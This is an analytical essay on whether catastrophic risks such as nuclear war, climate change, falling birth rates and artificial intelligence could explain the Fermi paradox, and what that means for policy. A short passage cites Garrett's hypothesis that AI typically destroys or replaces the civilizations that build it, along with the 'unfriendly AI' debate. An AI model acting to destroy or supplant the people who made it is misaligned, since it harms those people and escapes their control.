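The hazard rates of independent dangers add up. Ten dangers with a rate of 0.1% each are together as deadly as one with a rate of 1%, so many unlikely disasters combined might explain the Fermi paradox even though nuclear war and climate change do not.

Ćirković and Cathcart, in *Geo-engineering Gone Awry*, call it naive to attribute the absence of aliens to any single cause, and they suggest geo-engineering accidents as an additional one. Their example is a 2003 proposal to send a probe to the Earth's core inside a mass of molten iron, which would sink through a crack that a nuclear explosion might have to open. They fear such a project could release enough greenhouse gas from the Earth's interior to make the planet uninhabitable. The idea is very speculative, and they present it as only a partial solution, since such accidents would destroy only some civilizations.

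They also suggest why the oldest civilizations, whose absence is hardest to explain, might have faced greater danger. Radioactive elements were more abundant when their planets formed, so those planets would have been more geologically active. This would help the explanation, though it concerns geological dangers, not wars.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding the Great Filter*, tried to estimate how soon each of five dangers might end human civilization:

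| Danger | Average time in years | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 60 | Warheads average one megaton, and 100 megatons are enough for a nuclear winter |
| Climate change | 193 | The yearly chance of disaster rises from zero at 2 °C of warming to 99% at 12 °C |
| Asteroid impact | 1,754 | The higher of two asteroids' impact probabilities applies every year |
| Artificial intelligence | 40 | Supercomputers overtake the human brain in processing speed |
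| Pandemic | 16 | An influenza outbreak occurs that could grow into an epidemic |

If the first three averages represented steady risks, they would add up to a hazard rate of about 2.2% a year, and only about two civilizations in ten billion would survive for 1,000 years. That would be a powerful filter, but the estimates can't support it. The nuclear figure rises from 60 years to more than 18,000 if the average warhead is 300 kilotons and a nuclear winter requires 10,000 megatons. The asteroid figure implies that about 170 civilization-ending impacts have occurred since our species appeared. The last two figures don't measure destruction.

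Jiang and colleagues modeled each danger separately and left out the uncertainties. Like Sotos, they treat a civilization as destroyed once it can't communicate across interstellar distances, so their results include collapses from which people could recover.

A longer list of dangers would also stop fewer civilizations than simple multiplication suggests. Nine independent dangers that each stopped 90% of civilizations would leave only one in a billion. But a cautious and cooperative civilization would probably do better against all nine. If 1% of civilizations had a 90% chance of surviving each danger, 39% of that group would survive them all, leaving about four million out of a billion.

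### One cause behind many dangers

Civilizations might fail for the same underlying reason, even if the final disaster differs from one planet to another. In *Potential incompatibility of inherited behavior patterns with civilization* (2024), the palaeobiologist Olev Vinn proposes that all intelligent organisms inherit drives that suited their natural habitats but are dangerous in a technological society. A drive for status and power can lead to war, and a drive to control resources can lead to ecological crisis. Even curiosity may lead a species to use a dangerous technology too soon.

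Vinn's argument meets the universality requirement better than a list of dangers does. Natural selection presumably shapes life everywhere, so the argument doesn't depend on billions of unrelated political failures. If a civilization avoids nuclear war, the same evolved drives may still ruin it in another way.

But a universal drive can vary in strength between species, and it need not always be fatal. Vinn acknowledges that humans, who have these drives, are also exceptionally cooperative. A species descended from solitary hunters might have less desire for status than one that evolved in large, competitive groups. Vinn says only that inherited behaviour "may partially explain" why civilizations seem rare.

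Vinn (2025), in *How to solve the problem of inherited behavior patterns*, recommends education and new social values for now, and suggests that genetic engineering could change the drives themselves within 50 to 100 years. He adds that a very advanced species might already have overcome them entirely. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, between 37% and 61% of civilizations would survive long enough to try genetic engineering. For only three in a billion to survive a century, the hazard rate would have to be about 20% a year, which would have given humanity roughly a one in eight million chance of surviving from 1945 to 2026.

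Another proposed cause is growth itself. According to *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, cities' output and energy use grow faster than their populations, which leads to crises that only innovation can postpone. These crises come at shorter and shorter intervals, and once a whole planet behaves like one connected city, one eventually arrives before anyone can find a solution.

*Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, a published reply, doubts that nearly every civilization must either collapse or choose stability over growth. It argues that the theory underestimates the chance that civilizations keep growing, with occasional periods of reorganization. This objection is hard to answer with a theory based on human cities, because doing so would require evidence that alien societies grow in the same way and that almost none of them ever adapt.

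### A discovery that ruins almost everyone

Bostrom imagines a technology that nearly every advanced civilization discovers and almost none survives. Such a technology would avoid many of these difficulties. It wouldn't need thousands of years to work, and a peaceful civilization could be as vulnerable as a warlike one. The best candidate would be an experiment that looks harmless but destroys the planet the first time anyone performs it, leaving no chance to learn from a near miss. Physics is the same everywhere, so every curious species might eventually try it.

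Bostrom lists high-energy physics experiments among existential risks. However, cosmic rays already produce more energetic collisions than our particle accelerators do, and they haven't destroyed the Earth. Nobody has identified an experiment that would. Unlike nuclear war, this danger could destroy every civilization, but the only evidence for it is the silence it is supposed to explain.

Falling birth rates are a more familiar candidate. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes that intelligent species die out because they have too few children. He argues that almost any such species has few predators, has medicine that keeps more of its young alive, learns to control reproduction, and becomes prosperous enough to prefer other activities over having children.

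On Earth, the average number of children per woman fell from a peak of 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a stable population needs about 2.1. Dougan expects the average to settle at around 1.35. In his forecast, the world population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to about one billion by 2300, and drops below 10,000 soon after the year 3000.

This proposal doesn't depend on war, and prosperity could plausibly reduce birth rates on many planets. But the forecast assumes that nobody keeps having large families. A group of one million people that grew by 1% a year for 1,000 years would have 22 billion members, unless it ran out of food or space. Dougan replies that no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling birth rate, and children of large families may well choose to have small ones. Even so, the proposal works only if all such groups disappear on nearly every planet.

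The decline would also take centuries. Dougan suggests that a shrinking society might have too few workers and innovators for interstellar travel, but his own forecast still has two billion people in 2200, more than in 1900. They could build machines to continue the expansion after they were gone. He replies that machines will never become conscious and will stop working once their makers are gone, but a self-copying probe could keep following its instructions without being conscious.

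Researchers even disagree about whether the danger is too many people or too few. *Avoiding the "Great Filter"* (Jiang, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) names unchecked population growth as a factor in nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and dangerous artificial intelligence.

Nearly every technological civilization could develop artificial intelligence. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that it typically destroys civilizations before they have lasting settlements on other planets, limiting L to between 100 and 200 years. With his optimistic values for the other terms in the Drake equation, only one or two civilizations would be broadcasting in the galaxy at any time.

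But machines that replaced their makers might expand through space themselves, and Garrett acknowledges that they would be especially well adapted to it. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a post on the forum LessWrong about "unfriendly" artificial intelligence, quotes Hanson's remark that such a disaster "should be visible". One reader suggested that the machines might spread at almost the speed of light, giving us very little warning, but that doesn't explain why none arrived millions of years ago.

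The machines might also have no interest in resources beyond their own planetary system, but this would have to be true of almost all of them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that artificial intelligence might discourage expansion undertaken for prestige, but argues that the case for sending out small probes is still strong. Garrett also considers a nuclear war, started by automated weapons, that destroys both the machines and their makers. Such a war would still have to kill everyone on nearly every planet.

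### Too much coordination

Hanson has proposed a late filter that doesn't require anyone to die. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he distinguishes disasters caused by too little coordination, such as wars, from those caused by too much. In the second case, a powerful world government prevents expansion for as long as life survives, perhaps because it fears that settlers around other stars would escape its control and eventually become more powerful than it.

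Hanson doesn't consider this very likely, and he finds it hard to imagine such a ban lasting as long as an advanced civilization does. But he also thinks a war or other disaster would probably only delay expansion, because he expects the Earth to remain habitable for another 1.5 billion years, during which intelligent life could evolve again. He therefore concludes that we should worry about both kinds of filter about equally.

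If survival requires such a government, even the safest civilizations might stay silent. But a ban, like a civilization, is less likely to survive over longer periods. If a ban has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, only about one in 22,000 lasts 10,000 years.

The chance that a ban ends before the civilization does is

b / (b + d)

where b is the yearly chance that the ban ends and d is the yearly chance that the civilization dies out. If a civilization lasts a million years on average, d is one in a million. Suppose a billion civilizations have such bans, and each expands once its ban ends. To keep the galaxy quiet, b could be no more than about three in a million billion.

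## Why a poor explanation can still be a grave matter for policy

Governments have to decide what to do about nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases whether or not those dangers explain the Fermi paradox. Suppose nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction in the next century, which is close to Ord's rough odds. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is eight million deaths, and extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. But if every civilization at our stage faced the same chance once, 99.9% would survive, which is too many for that risk to explain the paradox.

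On Hanson's scale, which counts the Great Filter in factors of ten, the danger contributes

−log₁₀(0.999) ≈ 0.0004

of one factor. A galaxy with a billion civilizations needs about 8.5 factors to stay quiet, so it would take nearly 20,000 independent dangers of this size to explain the silence. Larger risks do better, but slowly:

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among eight billion people | Factors of ten removed from the pass rate |
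|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 80 million | 0.004 |
| 10% | 800 million | 0.05 |
| 50% | 4 billion | 0.3 |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | 1 |
| 99.9999997% | 8 billion | 8.5 |

If the risk that a civilization destroys itself rose from 0.1% to 10%, it would be an emergency for any government, but the share of civilizations that survive would fall only from 99.9% to 90%, which would do little to explain the Fermi paradox. Raising the risk from 90% to 99.9999997% would increase expected deaths by only about a tenth, but it would leave three survivors out of a billion civilizations instead of 100 million.

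The last column leaves out wars that people survive. If the survivors' descendants rebuild, a war that kills five billion people delays any eventual expansion but doesn't prevent it. Such wars may still account for most of the deaths we should expect. The superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear war that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 implies at least 31 million expected deaths from wars with survivors, while their estimate for extinction implies about six million.

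A government doesn't need a theory about the distant future to act on numbers like these. Longtermists, who hold that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, have argued for much more spending to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, object that one prominent version of this argument would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, and that democratic governments can't accept this as a basis for policy. If we count Sagan's 500 trillion future people, for instance, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 500 million lives.

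Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. As a rough calculation for the United States, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction over a century means about 3,400 expected American deaths a year. If the government values each life at $10 million, roughly what US agencies use, removing that risk would be worth $34 billion a year to Americans alone. A programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth $3.4 billion a year.

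### Parfit's comparison

How much worse extinction is than a war that leaves survivors depends on how we value people who don't yet exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit then asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

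If we count only deaths, the first step is 99 times as large as the second. With today's population, 7.92 billion people die in the first step and the remaining 80 million in the second. Parfit expected most people to consider the first step larger, but he thought the second was larger because it also ends human history.

Some moral principles support the majority view. According to one, an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for no one. The absence of future people would then not be worse, because nobody would exist to be harmed by it. In a recorded talk, Parfit called such principles "deeply mistaken", given what our successors could achieve in the next billion years, but he conceded that they are not obviously false.

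He was right about most people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the British public to make a similar comparison, with 80% dead instead of 99%. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the second step was larger. The share rose to 44% when the victims were zebras, which suggests that people focus on the immediate suffering when the victims are human. It was 50% among people reminded of the long-term consequences, and 77% among those told that survivors would go on to a very long and happy future.

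The disagreement affects which precautions come first. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a 10% chance that the survivors of such a war then die out. A government can either halve the chance of war or stock refuges well enough to ensure that the survivors don't die out. If only people alive today count, halving the chance of war is far better, because it saves an expected 79 million lives, while the refuges save 160,000. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people count too, the refuges are better. They eliminate the 0.2% chance of extinction, which saves an expected trillion future lives, while halving the chance of war saves half as many.

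Both programmes do good on either view, and both views treat nuclear war as unacceptable. Parfit's comparison therefore changes the order of policy priorities, but nuclear war remains one of them. Climate change also remains a priority, whether someone cares most about heat and hunger this century or about the small chance of a moist greenhouse.

Public opinion also shows that a risk can be too small to explain the Fermi paradox and still be large enough to be a top policy priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight public issues, behind health care and poverty but ahead of transport. The median American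 said the chance of extinction would have to be 30% for preventing it to become the highest priority of all. If every civilization faced a 30% chance of extinction, 700 million out of a billion would survive, which would still leave the galaxy crowded.

### The silence as a warning

Hanson also treated the silence as evidence about the dangers. If much of the filter lies ahead, he wrote, at least one scenario such as nuclear war or ecological collapse is much more probable than it looks.

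He suggested several precautions in response to such a warning. We might protect ecosystems even if doing so substantially slowed economic growth, and be especially careful with physics experiments that could conceivably destroy the world. We might also give much higher priority to projects like Biosphere 2, a sealed artificial habitat in Arizona, since a self-contained refuge could help some people survive a disaster.

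How strong the warning is depends on what we believed before looking at the sky. Take three hypotheses: an early filter, a late filter, and no filter, in which case many civilizations arise and at least some expand. Suppose we start by giving them probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%. The first two predict silence and the third rules it out, so we drop the third and scale up the others until they add to 100%:

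| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of silence if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 50% | 100% | 83% |
| Late filter | 10% | 100% | 17% |
| No filter | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The late filter has become more likely, as Hanson says it should, but the early filter has become more likely in the same proportion and is still five times as likely as the late one. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on existential risk, makes the point in *The Great Filter isn’t magic either* that an empty sky rules out the absence of any filter but doesn't change the relative odds of an early and a late one.

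Hanson's warning is therefore serious only for someone who already has reason to think the early steps were easy. If the starting probabilities were 1% for an early filter, 10% for a late one and 89% for none, silence would raise the probability of a late filter to 91%. Sandberg and colleagues' work on the origin of life is a reason not to start with these numbers, because we know too little to give an early filter only 1%.

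In the example, ordinary estimates of nuclear war and climate change belong in the bottom row with "no filter". If war destroyed nine out of ten civilizations in a crowded galaxy, we would still detect the survivors.

Other evidence can shift the odds between an early and a late filter, and Armstrong thinks much of it counts against a late one. Every year without a nuclear war makes it less credible that such a war is almost inevitable. Each bit of evidence against a late filter halves the odds in its favour, so 20 bits would be enough to overturn odds of a million to one. Our survival since 1945 would supply about 23 bits against a nuclear risk high enough to empty the galaxy within a century.

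We can dispute how much the peaceful years prove, because we could only look back on them if we had survived. The answer depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which is also the starting point of the most alarming argument for a late filter.

### Fear the risks we understand least

Armstrong draws a surprising conclusion for anyone who believes in a late filter. Suppose our best estimate of the overall risk from nuclear war is 10%, and one of two papers comes out. Paper A shows that earlier estimates left out many important facts, and that including them lowers the estimate to 5%. Paper B uses a lot of data and several lines of evidence to show that the real risk is 20%.

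Paper B should worry a government more, but paper A makes nuclear war a better candidate for the Great Filter. Estimates of 5%, 10% and 20% are all far too low for war to be the filter, unless they are badly wrong. Paper A makes such an error more plausible by showing that researchers in this field can overlook important facts, while paper B makes it less likely.

For example, suppose the chance that we have completely misunderstood nuclear war, and that it destroys practically every civilization, is 1 in 1,000 after paper A and 1 in a million after paper B. If many civilizations have arisen in our galaxy and it is still silent, nuclear war can explain the silence only if we have misunderstood it in this way. Nuclear war is therefore a thousand times better as a candidate explanation after paper A, even though its estimated risk is only a quarter of what it is after paper B.

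Armstrong advises fearing the risks with the most uncertain estimates rather than those with the highest estimates. He thinks a late filter should make us more worried about biotechnology, where current estimates are poor, but hardly more worried about asteroids, whose impact rates astronomers know well.

Researchers have studied the standard nuclear scenarios for decades, but they know much less about the extremes of nuclear war and climate change: weapons designed to kill survivors, clouds in a very hot atmosphere, and societies at 6 °C of warming. Someone who believes in a late filter should spend more of a research budget on these extremes than on refining the central forecasts.

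Uncertainty about a risk isn't enough to make it a plausible explanation for the Fermi paradox. If the risk could be anywhere between 1% and 60%, even the upper limit would leave 400 million surviving civilizations out of a billion. The range has to include near-certain doom for almost every kind of civilization, and most of the uncertainty about soot and warming doesn't extend that far.

### Counting observers

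In *SIA doomsday*, Katja Grace (2010) found a way to change the odds between an early and a late filter without any new evidence about nuclear war or climate change. She applies the self-indication assumption (SIA), the principle that we should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it says are in our position. The reasoning is that if more people like us exist, it is less surprising that we are among them.

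Hanson explains her example in *Very Bad News*. There are three possible worlds, each with three planets, and they differ only in where the filter lies. If the filter comes before our stage, it stops two planets and lets one through to intelligence. If it comes afterwards, all three planets produce civilizations, and the filter then stops them from leaving. We know that we are on a planet that has recently produced intelligence, so we count those planets:

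| Where the filter lies | Planets that reach our stage | Probability before | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Between life and intelligence | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Between intelligence and settling space | 3 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

The probability of a late filter rises from 33% to 60%. The shift is much larger with realistic numbers. If a galaxy with an early filter has one civilization and a galaxy with a late filter has a billion, someone who initially gave the late filter a one in a million chance would end up with odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

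Hanson had accepted the self-indication assumption (SIA) partly because it blocks another argument for early extinction. He wrote that he had now drastically increased his estimate of existential risk, and he became far more eager to improve humanity's refuges.

Grace went on to test two rivals to SIA. The self-sampling assumption favours hypotheses in which people like us make up a larger share of all observers of some chosen kind. Full non-indexical conditioning favours hypotheses that make it more likely that someone, somewhere, would have exactly our experiences. In *anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace explains that full non-indexical conditioning usually gives similar answers to SIA, because a larger population offers more chances for somebody to have those experiences. In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) concludes that both principles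 reliably imply a greater risk of extinction than we would otherwise think. The results of the self-sampling assumption depend on which observers we compare ourselves with.

Many philosophers reject SIA because of Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. Physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. They plan a simple experiment to decide between the theories, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Under SIA, the philosopher is right. Some defenders of SIA accept this, but SIA is an uncomfortable basis for nuclear weapons policy because it lets a count of hypothetical observers outweigh almost any physical evidence.

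Even people who accept SIA may not conclude that the filter is late. Xu (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, which is based on interviews with Carl Shulman, points out that civilizations which do expand could run computer simulations of people in our situation. If there were a trillion times as many simulated people as people on unexpanded worlds, SIA would favour expansion with simulations over a late filter by a trillion to one. Someone who follows Grace's reasoning can't easily dismiss this argument by doubting that simulated people would be conscious, because SIA multiplies even a small chance that they would be by trillions of observers. Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA, and claim only that it leads to the conclusion that we live in a simulation rather than that we are doomed.

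Grace's result also depends on which worlds we include. We could add a fourth world to her example, with no filter, where all three planets have reached our stage at about the same time and none has had time to expand. This world and the one with the late filter both have three planets in our position, so each now gets a probability of 3/8. Hart thought such timing would be a remarkable coincidence, so the fourth world should start with a low probability. But SIA raises that probability by the same factor as it raises the probability of the late filter.

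For policy, the more important weakness is that this argument counts anything that keeps civilizations at home as a late filter. SIA equally favors a galaxy where travel between stars is impossible and each civilization lives comfortably on its own planet. Xu quotes an example by Olson and Ord in which someone is unsure whether civilizations can expand at 10% or 90% of the speed of light. Slower expansion involves no catastrophe, but it leaves room for about 1,000 times as many civilizations like ours, so a person who applies SIA becomes 99.9% sure of the lower speed. An argument for a late filter therefore supports nuclear war only if we have some independent reason to favor war over harmless explanations such as slow travel.

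Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, reaches Hanson's practical advice without SIA. In *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, he recommends that we choose as if we were choosing for everyone in exactly our position, in every universe that might exist. Precautions help in universes where the filter is late, but waste resources where the only filter is early. If late-filter universes contain three civilizations like ours for each one in early-filter universes, precautions could be worthwhile even if both kinds of universe are equally likely. Dai also doubts that a late filter is bad news, since a universe with one contains more life. Hanson replied that people who know they have passed the early steps will naturally find it discouraging that the largest ones lie ahead.

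### Precautions that others must have tried

All this advice assumes that precautions against a late filter would work. *Future filter fatalism* (Shulman, 2012) gives a reason to doubt this, starting from an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day.

If a late filter has stopped nearly every civilization, it has stopped even those that saw it coming. Many of them presumably worked out the same argument and took whatever precautions seemed sensible, yet none filled the galaxy. So if we adopt a precaution, that is evidence that it fails, because civilizations like ours would presumably have tried it too.

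The strength of that evidence depends on how many others tried the same thing. Suppose 100 million out of a billion civilizations agreed to limit their weapons in order to survive and expand. For the galaxy to have even a 5% chance of being silent, each one's chance of success could be no more than about three in 100 million. If only ten civilizations tried some stranger plan, it could work 26% of the time and still leave a 5% chance of silence. Shulman therefore thinks we could expect a precaution to save us only if we were very confident that adopting it was highly unusual. Knowing about the Great Filter is surely too common to qualify. He adds that a precaution might still improve our chances, even if we remained almost certain to fail.

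Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, propose that humanity choose its strategy at random to avoid making the same predictable mistake as other civilizations. But if many other civilizations had done this, a few should have found a strategy that worked, and we would see them.

Armstrong is less troubled, and asks whether people who take the Great Filter seriously run the world today, or are ever likely to. If civilizations seldom act on the argument, few have tested the precautions that follow from it, so the silence is weak evidence about whether they work. Ideally, he suggests, powerful people would take the argument seriously, and we would have evidence that they had been hard to persuade.

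The silence is evidence about whether civilizations expand through space, not about whether treaties prevent nuclear war or limit climate change. A billion civilizations could have controlled their weapons and cooled their planets, and then been stopped from expanding by something else thousands of years later, but their treaties would have saved billions of lives in the meantime.

The puzzle also disappears if the filter is early, because then hardly any civilizations have got far enough to try anything. In the three-hypothesis example, the chance of a late filter is 17%. If a treaty would otherwise halve a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction and save an expected four million lives, the possibility of a late filter lowers that to about 3.3 million. This estimate assumes that the treaty would be worthless if the filter is late, which is far too pessimistic.

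### What a policymaker can learn from the silence

The silence should have some influence on a policymaker's view of nuclear war, and it is possible to estimate how much. Suppose nuclear war ordinarily has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity. Suppose also that if there is a late filter, there is a 1% chance that nuclear war is the cause, through some fatal regularity that nobody has noticed. The total risk is then roughly

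0.1% + 1% × the probability of a late filter

With the starting probabilities used above, the late filter has a 10% chance before we look at the sky and a 17% chance afterwards. The total risk from nuclear war therefore rises from 0.2% to about 0.27%. This increase is small compared with the sevenfold difference between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and its nuclear experts. Better evidence about how high the smoke from a burning city rises, or a change in the number of warheads, could easily change the estimate more. The same calculation applies to climate change, for which Ord gives the same odds.

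It would be just as wrong to find the silence reassuring. Some civilizations would escape nuclear war or climate change, but humanity may not be one of them, and their survival wouldn't keep people from starving after a nuclear war on Earth.

Discovering life on Mars that arose independently could change these numbers. If it made an early filter ten times less likely relative to a late one, the probability of a late filter would rise from 17% to 67%, and the total risk from nuclear war would rise to almost 0.8%. That would strengthen the case for disarmament. But under the same assumptions, there would be a 66% chance that something other than nuclear war keeps civilizations from expanding, so it would be even more urgent to find out what that is and whether it is deadly.
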